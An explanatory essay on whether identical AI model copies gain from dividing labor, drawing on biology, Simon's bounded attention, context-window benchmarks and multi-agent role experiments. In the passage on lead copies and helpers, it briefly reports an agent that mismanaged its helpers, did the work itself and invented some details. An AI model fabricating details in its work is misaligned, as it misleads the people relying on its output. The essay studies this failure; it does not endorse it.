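$$\frac{F}{m} = L\,(1+m)^{\bar{y}_*-1},$$

which falls as the firm grows whenever coordination is below 1, so the best AI firm would be as small as possible. Above 1 a giant firm would still form, but only because copies build on one another's work, which they could do even if they all had the same job. The model therefore assumes, and doesn't explain, that identical workers produce more when they take different parts of a task.

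## Why do genetically identical cells and insects divide labor?

Biology has many examples of genetically identical workers that do different parts of a task. One is Volvox, a green alga that forms hollow balls about the size of a pinhead. A colony of the best-studied species has around 2,000 small body cells, which beat whip-like flagella to keep it swimming, and about 16 much larger cells that do all the reproducing. The body cells die soon after the young colonies leave. Both kinds of cell come from a single parent cell and have the same genes.

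Siphonophores, such as the Portuguese man o' war, look like jellyfish but are colonies of attached animals that all bud from one fertilized egg. Some members digest food and others reproduce. Many species also have members that only pump water to move the colony. These have no mouths, so they live on what their neighbors digest. Aphids reproduce without mating for much of the year, so daughters are clones of their mothers. In some species, some of the young become soldiers that have thickened forelegs or sharp horns. The soldiers attack predators and often never reproduce.

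Ant and bee castes are weaker evidence about copies because queens and workers are usually relatives, not clones. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so two of her workers share about three-quarters of their genes if they have the same father and only about a quarter if they don't. Genetic differences may therefore explain some of the differences in what workers do. Diversity can also help a colony. *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* (Psalti, Gohlke and Libbrecht, 2021) found that small ant colonies raised more young when their workers came from three source colonies.

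Castes also differ in how permanent they are. Field (2025) notes in *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* that adult insects often can't change roles when castes have different bodies. Honeybee workers can, nursing larvae when young and foraging when older. Both patterns occur in termites, according to *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*. In species that live inside the wood they eat, each termite typically does every task as it ages and finally reproduces. In species that leave the nest to find food, young termites develop into either breeders or helpers. A hospital's AI copy that reads scans in the morning and prepares bills in the afternoon is more like the wood-dwelling termite in changing tasks.

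Genetically identical organisms don't always specialize, though. Simpson (2012), in *The evolutionary history of division of labour*, notes that many colonial animals still have no specialized members after as much as 500 million years of evolution.

### One genome, several kinds of worker

Every cell in a Volvox colony has the genes for both jobs. A gene affects a cell only when the cell is using it (gene expression), and the two kinds of cell use different genes. Size triggers this difference. A few lopsided divisions early in development make some cells larger than the rest, and these become the reproductive ones. A female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what the workers feed it.

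Some species of cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that photosynthesize, grow as filaments in which most cells photosynthesize and reproduce, while a few become sterile and fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen from the air into a form the filament can use. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (Cooper, Frost and colleagues, 2021) describes how signals between neighboring cells determine which cells do each job.

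The genome is roughly like a model's weights, and the trigger is like the context that the operator gives each copy. Different triggers can lead identical workers to do different jobs, but the workers might still do better if each did a bit of everything.

### When specialists do better

Suppose two cells form a group. Each gives a share $x$ of its effort to reproduction and the remaining $1-x$ to survival, so it adds $x^a$ to the group's reproduction and $(1-x)^a$ to its survival. The group needs both, so its success $W$ is total reproduction times total survival:

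$$W = \left(x_1^a + x_2^a\right)\left((1-x_1)^a + (1-x_2)^a\right).$$

If both cells split their effort evenly between the two tasks, $x$ is one half for each and $W = 4^{1-a}$. If one cell only reproduces and the other only helps the group survive, both totals are 1, so $W = 1$ for any value of $a$.

| $a$ | Doubling a cell's effort on a task multiplies its output by | Two generalists | Two specialists |
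|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |

Specialists do better when $a$ is above 1, that is, when returns accelerate as a cell puts more into one task. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, trace this idea to Adam Smith's claim that workers become more dexterous by practicing one task. But cells don't need practice to have accelerating returns, and Cooper and colleagues give two other causes. One is that a task may require a minimum effort. In Volvox and its relatives, a cell has to grow to the size of a whole daughter colony before it can reproduce, so half the effort may produce nothing. The other is that two tasks may interfere. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which degrades the enzymes that fix nitrogen, so a cell that tries to do both wastes much of its effort.

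In Becker and Murphy's model, human workers get accelerating returns because skills take time to learn. AI copies start with their skills, so their returns are linear ($a = 1$) unless something else raises $a$. Interference between tasks could still raise it, because interference doesn't depend on learning.

Identical cells can also gain from specializing without accelerating returns. *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor* (Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner, 2012) describes two other routes, which Cooper and colleagues derive again for helping and reproducing. First, some cells may be better placed for one task. In a branching group, cells with three neighbors receive more help than cells with two, so the group does better if the cells with three neighbors reproduce and the others help. Second, help is worth more to a cell that is reproducing heavily, so the group may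 gain from matching helpers with reproducers.

### Who shares with whom

How much matching helps depends on which cells are connected. Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020), in *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, modeled cells that can share the benefits of survival work with their neighbors but can't share reproduction. (Two cells can't each grow halfway towards dividing and then combine their efforts.) They multiply each cell's reproduction $b_i$ by the survival benefit $s_i$ it ends up with, and add the results:

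$$W = \sum_i b_i s_i.$$

If all the cells share the total benefit equally, $W$ is total reproduction times total survival, divided by the number of cells. Specialists again do better only if $a$ is above 1.

Now put four cells in a ring, where each keeps a third of its survival benefit and gives a third to each neighbor. With $a = 1$, four generalists have a reproduction and a survival benefit of one half each, so $W = 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$. If helpers and reproducers alternate around the ring, each reproducer gets a third from each of two helpers, and

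$$W = 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

Specialists do better here because helpers, which don't reproduce, keep only a third of their output. If all four cells shared equally, helpers would keep half, and $W$ would be 1.

The specialists' score doesn't change with $a$, but the generalists' score rises as $a$ falls. At $a = 0.9$ the generalists score 1.15, still below the specialists' 1.33. The scores are equal at about $a = 0.79$. So in a ring, specialization can be better even when returns diminish slightly. Yanni and colleagues also tried random networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 cells, and specialization arose most easily when cells had only a few connections.

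Cooper and colleagues agree that diminishing returns don't rule out specialization, but they add that the cells must coordinate who does what. Suppose each cell in the ring picks its role by a coin toss. Some rings will consist entirely of helpers, and in others the helpers will sit side by side. The average score drops to 2/3, well below that of the generalists. Cooper and colleagues show that random roles make specialization worthwhile only if returns accelerate, whatever the shape of the group. Without accelerating returns, a signal for assigning roles would have had to evolve before specialization or along with it, so they think accelerating returns are the likelier starting point in many cases.

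They also found that specialization with linear returns can evolve even in a group where everyone is connected, provided that an average member gains more from a helper's work than the helper does. The stalk cells of a slime mold, for example, lift other cells so that those cells can disperse, but get no such benefit themselves.

Coordination is a smaller obstacle for AI. Copies don't need to evolve a signal, because an operator can assign roles by putting a different instruction in each copy's context. Showing that the roles are worth assigning would be harder.

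### Ants with the same genes and the same age

Groups can also divide labor without anyone assigning roles. The best experimental evidence comes from the clonal raider ant, a queenless species in which every worker can lay eggs without mating, so the young are nearly identical genetically. The workers all lay during the same period, so the young emerge in batches of the same age. In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018), Yuko Ulrich, Daniel Kronauer and their colleagues used these batches to vary group size while keeping genes and age constant.

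Researchers set up colonies of 1 to 16 ants, marked each ant with dots of paint and followed them with cameras. The observations lasted 45 days, according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*. Some ants spent more time with the larvae and others away from the nest, and these differences persisted. This division of labor appeared in colonies as small as six ants, and individual ants kept more consistently to their own work as group size increased.

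*Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (Ulrich, 2019) reports that ants in the larger colonies also lived longer and had more offspring, which grew faster. Small colonies often left the larvae unattended, while large ones almost never did.

The team's mathematical model attributes most of this gain in stability to group size itself and a smaller part to specialization. For example, if each ant is away from the nest a quarter of the time, independently of the others, a lone ant leaves its larvae unattended 25% of the time. Six ants leave them unattended about 0.02% of the time, even if all six behave identically. So the experiment is good evidence that nearly identical workers specialize, but weaker evidence that specialization made the colonies succeed.

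The model uses response thresholds. An ant starts a task when the need for it, such as the colony's hunger, is strong enough for that ant. Write $s$ for the strength of the need and $\theta$ for the ant's threshold (a different quantity from Becker and Murphy's $\theta$). In the version that Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, describe, an idle ant that notices the need starts work with probability

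$$P = \frac{s^{\eta}}{s^{\eta} + \theta^{\eta}},$$

where a larger $\eta$ makes the response more abrupt. Take $\eta = 2$ and a hunger level of 10. An ant with a threshold of 10 goes foraging with probability 50%, and one with a threshold of 20 with probability 20%. The first ant usually goes, the colony's hunger falls, and the second has even less reason to leave the nest. A small difference between two ants can therefore turn into a lasting difference in their jobs.

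This simple model was enough to explain the results, although Ulrich and her collaborators had first expected to need to add social interactions. It assumes that the ants' thresholds differ slightly but doesn't explain why.

A later experiment found the same pattern in a different task. In *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a dead ant of another species into colonies of four or eight clonal raider ants, all 77 days old. They ran three trials and counted how often each ant tried to sting the intruder. In a single trial, one ant met the intruder 14 times and never stung, while another tried to sting in 13 of 18 encounters. Ants that stung more in one trial tended to do so in the next, and nestmates differed more in the larger colonies. Larger colonies also stung the intruder more, but they had more ants, so this doesn't show that specialization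 improved the defense.

Differences in thresholds don't fully explain how ants divide labor. Ulrich and colleagues compared 120 colonies, some with one type of ant and others with an even mix of two. If the types differed only in their thresholds, mixing them should have made their behavior diverge. Ants with different bodies did diverge, but mixing ants of different ages had no detectable effect, and ants with different genes behaved more alike when mixed. The model could reproduce all three results only when the types also differed in how efficiently they worked. For example, an efficient ant living with less efficient ones does part of their share of the work. Differences in the larvae's demands helped explain the details.

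Specialization can appear even when nothing selected for it. In the simulations in *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, it emerges just from animals foraging when hungry and sharing food. A group with settled roles is therefore not necessarily better off for having them, and the same caution applies to AI copies that drift into different jobs.

### Which states conflict for an AI?

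In most of the clear biological cases, one body can't be in two useful states at once. An ant can't guard larvae and forage at the same time. *Evolution, phylogenetic distribution and functional ecology of division of labour in trematodes* describes a similar conflict in colonies of parasitic flukes, where a small body is better for reaching and attacking competitors and a large one produces more offspring. Sharing genes doesn't remove these conflicts, so it doesn't prevent specialization.

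A conflict between two states doesn't always require different workers, because one worker may be able to alternate between them. Some single-celled cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesize by day and fix nitrogen at night. A group needs different workers when it needs both states at the same time, as an ant colony needs some ants at the nest while others forage. The same workers need to stay in each state only if switching is slow or difficult, as it would be for a fluke that had to change its size.

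Robots have bodies, so they face many of the same conflicts. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015) used artificial evolution to study groups of identical robots in which some do the first stage of a job and others do the second. A hospital with two identical delivery robots may keep one on each floor to save elevator trips.

Software copies have fewer conflicts between tasks, but they have some. Suppose the hospital wants two independent readings of a scan. The second reading must come from a copy that doesn't have the first report in its context. Or suppose one copy is writing a long report when a patient's heart monitor sounds an alarm. If it checks for alarms only between jobs, the hospital needs another copy to watch the monitor. The copies need different contexts in the first case and must work at the same time in the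 second, but neither case requires different weights, and the copies could exchange jobs the next day. Only tests on models can settle whether instructions to invent and instructions to criticize also interfere with each other within one context.

The fluke's problem with size has a counterpart in AI, since a model can't be both small and large. But a small model and a large one are different models, so this conflict is not a reason for copies of either one to specialize.

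The analogy is weakest for reproduction, the subject of most of the biological theory. A Volvox colony has to set some cells aside to produce the next generation, and its body cells leave no descendants. The hospital doesn't need to set any AI copies aside for reproduction, because new copies come from the stored weights.

Changing jobs is also much easier for a copy than for most of these animals. A soldier aphid that has grown weapons can't replace them with ovaries, whereas an operator can switch a copy from billing to reading scans by replacing its context. The ants also started with small differences, which their work then made more visible. Two copies with the same weights and context differ only because of randomness in how they generate answers, unless they keep separate memories of their work that make them diverge.

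## Does a limited context window act like scarce human attention?

A person can know several fields well and still be unable to think about them all at once. The economist Herbert Simon made such limits central to the study of organizations. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), criticized theories in which people know everything relevant and always choose the best option. Simon argued that real people have limited knowledge and can do only so much calculation, which he called bounded rationality. They can find the best answer to a simplified problem or accept a good enough answer to a realistic one. He saw limits in computers too, and wrote of "the limited computational powers of men and computers".

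In a 1971 essay (quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015), Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. He concluded that a new department or computer in an organization saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

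### Passing on the rare problems

Knowledge and attention are both scarce in a human organization, and one common arrangement reduces how much people must learn by using more of some people's time. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes firms like those in Ide and Talamàs's model, where most workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists.

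Suppose each billing clerk at the hospital meets one problem an hour and can solve a share $q$ of them. A specialist needs $h$ hours for each problem that a clerk passes on, so she can support

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-q)}$$

clerks. If clerks can solve 90% of their problems and she needs half an hour for each of the others, she can support 20 clerks. None of them has to learn the rare billing rules, but she spends all her time helping and prepares no bills herself. If the clerks studied until they could solve 95%, she could support 40.

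*Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* found some support for a related theory in 1992 census data on thousands of American law offices. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, say the evidence so far confirms many of the theory's main implications, though they call this research "nascent".

Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021), in *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, tested whether people find the arrangement without anyone telling them to. They put 168 students in Frankfurt into groups of three for 20 rounds. In each round, every student chose to be a worker or a manager and picked either "orange" or "silver" knowledge, both of which were free. The students couldn't discuss these choices. Each worker then faced 100 abstract problems, of which $p$ needed orange knowledge and the rest silver. Managers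 received no problems directly but could solve those that workers passed to them.

The group earned 10 points for each problem it solved and lost 25 for each worker who asked for help. Three workers with orange knowledge, each solving $p$ problems, earned $30p$ points. Two such workers and a manager with silver knowledge could solve all 200 of the workers' problems and earn $2{,}000 - 50 = 1{,}950$ points. The group earned more with a manager only if $p$ was below 65.

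In half of the groups $p$ was 55, so a manager raised earnings from 1,650 to 1,950. In the others $p$ was 75, and a manager lowered earnings from 2,250 to 1,950. Almost no group had a sensible arrangement in the first round. By the last round, 64% of the groups that needed a manager had organized themselves correctly, and so had 71% of those that didn't.

Becker and Murphy's theory suggests that the more complex arrangement should have been harder to reach, but Klockmann and colleagues found no significant difference. They think calling the roles "worker" and "manager" may have helped. Two of the 28 groups that didn't need a manager settled on having one anyway, and most of their members seemed satisfied.

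Although knowledge was free, no student could have both orange and silver knowledge. That rule doesn't apply to copies of a general model. Three workers with both kinds would solve all 300 problems and earn 3,000 points without asking for help.

So the limit on learning gives copies no reason to adopt Garicano's arrangement. But a copy that knows every billing rule may still overlook one when its context contains 300 pages of invoices.

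### How much can a copy use at once?

The most obvious limit is the length of the context window. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude 4.5 Opus, 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and about a million for Gemini 3 Flash. If the material is longer than the window, the operator has to leave some of it out.

Models also become less reliable as their input grows, well before the window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In its main test, a model had to answer a question using one sentence hidden in a long text. The researchers kept the question and the sentence the same and added irrelevant text, so that only the length changed. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Chroma has an interest in this result because it works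 on retrieval, which lets a model avoid reading long texts. Later tests by other groups had similar results.

Zeng and colleagues tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as finding exam dates in emails and on a course website and entering them in a spreadsheet. They created versions of the tasks with 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of material and ran 75 trials at each length. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded.

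| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Gemini's runs with 128,000 tokens of material averaged about 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its context window, so it wasn't short of room. In one failure, an agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop's catalog, found none that met the conditions and stopped, although the catalog had more than 200. In another, a model correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

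Part of this decline comes from the amount of work rather than the length of the context. A list of fifty exams gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a list of five, even if the instructions are identical. Harder tasks can also lower performance when the length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several basic versions, but their scores dropped sharply on the harder ones.

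An agent's own history can also make it perform worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, cites research in which web agents succeeded in 40–50% of short tasks but in fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a long interaction. The information they needed was still in the context window, but they mostly lost track of the goal and repeated themselves.

One possible cause is a mechanism in language models that is also called attention, though it isn't what Simon meant by the word. Before producing a token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score of $s$ and $n$ irrelevant ones have a score of zero, the relevant token gets a weight of

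$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+n}.$$

With $s = 10$, the relevant token gets 52% of the weight among 20,000 irrelevant tokens but only 10% among 200,000. Real models calculate many sets of weights and can learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, so this example shows how length could dilute information, but not by how much it does in practice.

### Distraction, tools and cost

Some irrelevant material does more harm than the rest. In one of Chroma's tests, models had to find in a text the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The researchers then added similar sentences, such as one about advice from a professor. Even one of these distractors lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Claude models more often declined to answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

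This suggests that the hospital should give different patients separate copies before it gives different professions separate copies. When a copy reads Mrs. Lee's scan, last quarter's ledger is irrelevant, but a scan of another patient's similar tumor is a distractor. Using a new copy for each patient would keep out such scans, even if that copy also prepared the patient's bill. But when Chroma varied the topic of the surrounding text, it made a clear difference in one of two collections and almost none in the other, so similarity of subject alone doesn't predict how much a text will distract.

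Tools take up context as well, because a model needs a description of each tool it can use. The best evidence that these descriptions can overload a model is indirect, because it comes from descriptions of book chapters. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about books. They compared giving the agent a single index that it opened when needed with keeping a description of every chapter in context throughout. With GPT-5.4-mini in one agent program, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 91% with the index and 64% with the chapter descriptions. In another program, the same model did about equally well either way. A hospital that loads 200 tool descriptions into every copy might see a similar drop in accuracy.

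Long contexts also take more computation. In a standard design, each token is compared with all the tokens before it, so a text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons for each set of weights. A copy that reads 200,000 tokens makes 20 billion comparisons, while ten copies that each read 20,000 tokens make 2 billion in total. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to the length, and developers have ways to skip some comparisons, so the actual reduction in computation is less than tenfold. The ten copies never compare a token in one part with a token in another, which is a problem if the answer depends on both.

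### A lead copy and its helpers

Suppose the hospital asks whether to replace a scanner that keeps breaking down. The relevant files come to 600,000 tokens of clinical trials, safety notices, maintenance logs, invoices and staff complaints. A lead copy of the model receives the question and a list of the files. It writes five assignments, each with the question, the files to read and the kind of answer needed. The operator's software then starts five more copies.

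Each helper reads 120,000 tokens in its own context and returns a summary of 1,000. The lead copy therefore reads 5,000 tokens of findings instead of 600,000 tokens of files. The helpers easily meet Simon's condition, because each takes in 120 tokens for every one it passes on. If each group of files takes 20 minutes to read, helpers working at the same time finish in 20 minutes instead of 100. The helper reading the safety notices isn't distracted by the complaints, and the lead copy has plenty of room left in its context to weigh the findings.

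However, the maintenance log shows that all six breakdowns happened on hot afternoons, and an invoice shows that the hospital canceled the service contract for the room's air conditioning in May. One helper reports "six breakdowns since June" and the other gives the total cost of repairs. Both summaries are accurate, but they omit the hot afternoons and the canceled contract, so the lead copy recommends a new scanner when the hospital only needs to repair the air conditioning. A single copy with both files in its context might have connected these details, though it might also have missed the connection among 600,000 tokens. The lead copy can send a helper back for more detail, but only if something in a summary prompts it to ask.

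Tests have found drawbacks both to keeping a long history in context and to retrieving only parts of it. *AgentLongBench* (2026) used puzzles in which every earlier clue matters. A model with the full history in its context did better at most lengths than versions that stored and retrieved parts of it, because losing one clue could make the puzzle impossible to solve. But even with the full history, scores fell below 40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 30 for GPT-4.1 at a million tokens.

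The lead copy may also manage its helpers badly. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Opus with 128,000 tokens of material inside Anthropic's own agent software, which let it start helpers. It succeeded in 26.7% of trials, compared with 34.0% without the software. In some runs it started many helpers without giving them the tools they needed, did the work itself after all, and invented some of the details. The software had other features too, so helpers may not explain the whole drop. (Fairer comparisons between one agent and several need both to use the same amount of compute.)

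A short program can sometimes do the helper's job. Zeng and colleagues let models write code that called the tools, filtered the results and returned only what was needed. For instance, a program could check every page of a product catalog and return only the items low in stock. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Like the helper, the program reads more than it returns, and it applies the same checks to every page. It works only if the copy knows in advance what to look for, so it could list the scanner's breakdowns but would probably miss the weather.

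### Will copies still need separate contexts?

As context windows get longer, a job that needs five helpers today might fit in one context, as long as the model can use the whole window well. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Developers have released stronger models since, so the point at which accuracy falls may already have moved.

A copy can also leave most material outside its context until it needs it. In retrieval, a search program finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Skills, which the copy loads on demand, give it more control. A skill is a folder of instructions and documents with a short description, and only the description stays in the context. A hospital could write a skill for each insurer's billing rules, and a copy preparing a bill would open the one it needed. The copy could then handle an unusual bill itself,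 whereas a clerk in Garicano's firm would pass it to a person who knows the rules.

He and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B, all fairly small models. On a single book, packaging the text as a skill helped some agents, but it added nothing for an agent that already searched the text for the names in the question and read only the matching passages. With twenty books, that same agent scored 0.26 on open questions in English when it had to search the raw texts and 0.46 when it had a skill for each book. They conclude that the method gives an agent more usable context but doesn't make it more intelligent.

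The results with the twenty books also support the other side. Even with skills, accuracy fell and each correct answer cost more as the library grew. A hospital with a better AI system will probably give it more to read, such as ten years of maintenance logs instead of one. AI copies also write a great deal. If a thousand copies each write a 1,000-token summary every day, whoever has to read them all receives a million tokens a day.

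Longer context windows will probably let one copy handle many jobs that now need several, while people will probably find larger jobs that still need helpers. A human manager is more constrained because her attention doesn't grow from year to year. Running more copies adds to the total attention available, but it doesn't enlarge the one context window where their findings have to be combined.

An operator also has more control over a copy's attention than a manager has over an employee's. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, describe how firms guide attention through incentives, communication and control systems. An operator can remove the other patients' files so they can't distract the copy.

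The resulting focus is temporary. The helper that read the maintenance logs knows more about the scanner that morning than any other copy, but by the afternoon it may be preparing bills. Its focus would last longer only if its notes were worth keeping for the next breakdown, and then the hospital would have to decide whether to keep them with one copy or share them with all.

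## Do identical copies do better when they are given different roles?

Developers often build AI teams by giving copies of one model different jobs, such as planning the work, carrying it out and reviewing it. The copies have the same weights and therefore the same skills. Some experiments have found that such teams beat a single copy, and others have found that they don't. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters held constant.

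### What a fair test needs

Suppose the hospital compares one copy that reads a scan and writes the report with a team in which one copy plans, one reads and one reviews. If the team makes fewer mistakes, the roles may not be the reason, because three copies may have used three times as much compute. A single copy might have done as well with three attempts. A fair test therefore uses the same model and the same total compute for both.

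Teams with and without roles also need the same information for a fair comparison. In most AI teams, each copy receives feedback through the same written template as its role instructions, so a researcher who deletes the roles may delete the feedback too. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using Google's Gemma 4 model. A team with roles and feedback corrected 22% of the problems it first got wrong. A team without roles corrected 5% when it had no feedback and 61% when it did. Roles looked useful only when the team without them also lacked feedback.

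The software that runs the team can also distort a comparison by slowing the team down. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, asked GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI, what 2 + 2 is. A direct request took half a second. The same request took about 31 seconds through Concordia, a program in which agents interact via a simulated environment. A stripped-down program that the researchers wrote with the same basic design answered in about half a second.

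### One copy playing every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) starts from the argument that one copy of a model can replace a whole team of copies. At each step of the team's work, a copy receives its role instructions and the history so far, which together determine the probability of each message it could produce. Any other copy given the same instructions and history has the same probability of producing each message. One copy can therefore take the planner's instructions first, then the reader's, then the reviewer's. Because this holds at every step, the paper concludes that the single copy and the team produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities.

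This simulation proposition has three conditions. The tools must return the same result for the same input. The rule for choosing which role acts next can depend only on the visible history and the tool results. The model must either choose its words by a fixed rule or use the same random draws in both arrangements.

The argument also depends on the single copy seeing exactly what each team member would have seen. In the paper's experiments it usually saw more, because the researchers kept one conversation going and added each new role's instructions at the end. Under that setup, a second reading of a scan would not be independent. The proposition also leaves out time, which matters because one copy has to play the roles in turn while several copies can work at once.

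A single conversation can save compute, because the model stores the text it has already processed and reuses it at the next step (a method called key-value caching). Let $L_t$ be the length of the text visible at step $t$, and $\Delta L_t$ the part that is new since the previous step. Apart from the cost of writing the answers, which is the same for both,

$$\text{separate copies} \propto \sum_t L_t, \qquad \text{one copy} \propto \sum_t \Delta L_t.$$

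Suppose a patient file has 10,000 tokens and the work takes five steps, with 1,000 new tokens added after each of the first four. Five separate copies, each doing one step, process 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 14,000 tokens, or 60,000 in total. One copy doing all five steps processes 14,000. This assumes that each team member reads from the beginning. If an operator lets identical copies share stored results, the team could get some of the same saving.

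The researchers tested the proposition with two programs that design workflows automatically, the existing AFlow and their own OneFlow, which favors cheaper workflows with fewer agents. They ran each workflow on GPT-4o mini, first as a team and then as one continuous conversation. The scores are out of 100.

| Test | AFlow, team | AFlow, one copy | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
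| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With OneFlow, one copy did at least as well as the team on every test. With AFlow, it did worse on four of the six, including a substantial loss of 3.7 points on HotpotQA. The extra history may have distracted it. On another test, which required using tools to plan trips, one copy matched the teams' success rate.

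The estimated cost of AFlow's workflows fell by as much as 63% when one copy ran them. The researchers calculated this saving for an ideal cache because they couldn't control caching on OpenAI's servers. They measured speed directly on Qwen-3 8B, a small open model that they ran themselves. One copy ran AFlow's workflow about as fast as the team did, but with OneFlow's workflow it finished 31% fewer problems per second than the team did.

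Dividing the job into steps did seem to help. When the researchers only told GPT-4o mini to reason step by step, it scored 50.9 on MATH and 78.9 on DROP, lower than either workflow scored with one copy. This comparison isn't fair either, because the workflows probably used more compute. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from having a sequence of steps, which one copy can follow alone.

### Taking the roles away

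Yang and colleagues compared the same team with and without roles. The team was three copies of a model, which worked on competition mathematics problems for up to six rounds. In the version with roles, a planner broke the problem down, an executor solved it and a reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. An evaluator that had the correct answer then passed or failed the submission, and sent back a hint if it failed. In the version without roles, all three copies received the same short instruction to work on the problem together, and the third to respond decided whether to submit. Both versions used the same model, made the same number of calls to it and had the same access to feedback.

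Without roles, the copies mostly didn't divide the work. All three gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% when they had roles. But the first answer the team submitted was just as accurate without roles for Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3, and about five points more accurate for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may have benefited from three separate attempts at each problem because its answers vary more, but they didn't test this.

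The two versions differed much more after a wrong first answer. Of the 236 problems that both Gemma 4 teams first got wrong, the role-free team alone corrected 89, and the team with roles alone corrected 4. The reviewer was the main reason. On problems the team had first got wrong, the team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers, while the role-free team submitted 3.20. In 84 of 316 such cases, the reviewer never approved anything, so the team received no feedback.

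The researchers then kept every role instruction the same but submitted the team's answer after every round, whatever the reviewer decided. The share of failures that the team corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The role-free team corrected 54.9% on the same problems, which was not a statistically significant difference. Skill can't explain the improvement, because the same model played all three roles and its first answers were no more accurate than before. Because the reviewer could no longer withhold an answer, the team learned more often that it was wrong. Yang and colleagues ran this version only once, with one model on 400 problems, and describe it as exploratory.

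They also cut the role-free team's runs short so that both teams had received the same number of verdicts. The difference in recovery then shrank to 0.9 percentage points in favor of the team with roles, with an interval from −1.4 to +3.3. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method guaranteed a tie wherever the team with roles had received only one verdict. Neither team could correct anything after a single failure.

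The experiment doesn't show that a hospital's reviewers should approve everything, because its evaluator was told the correct answer, a wrong submission did no harm, and work stopped as soon as an answer was right. If a senior radiologist had to check each submission, approving everything would give her about two and a half times as many to check for each case the team first got wrong. A cautious reviewer would save her time and might also protect patients. The experiment is good evidence that the right to submit can matter more than who does which part of the work, but the best use of that right depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

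Enforcing the roles more strictly didn't raise overall accuracy either. The researchers gave the planner an output form with no space for a final answer, so that it couldn't do the executor's job. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished, because the copies kept producing output that didn't fit the form. With unfinished runs counted as wrong, accuracy fell by 2.25 points for Gemma 4 and didn't change significantly for the other two models.

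### Two results in favor of roles

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGroupChat-V2*, found a large benefit from roles. They had two to five copies of Qwen2.5-72B discuss 100 hard mathematics problems. In one version, every copy was a "math expert". In the other, each had a specialty: finding errors, logical reasoning, understanding the question, calculating or checking the solution. With five copies, the specialists solved an average of 53.5% of the problems and the identical experts 31.5%. Adding copies helped the specialists, who averaged 32.5% with two, but made the identical experts slightly worse.

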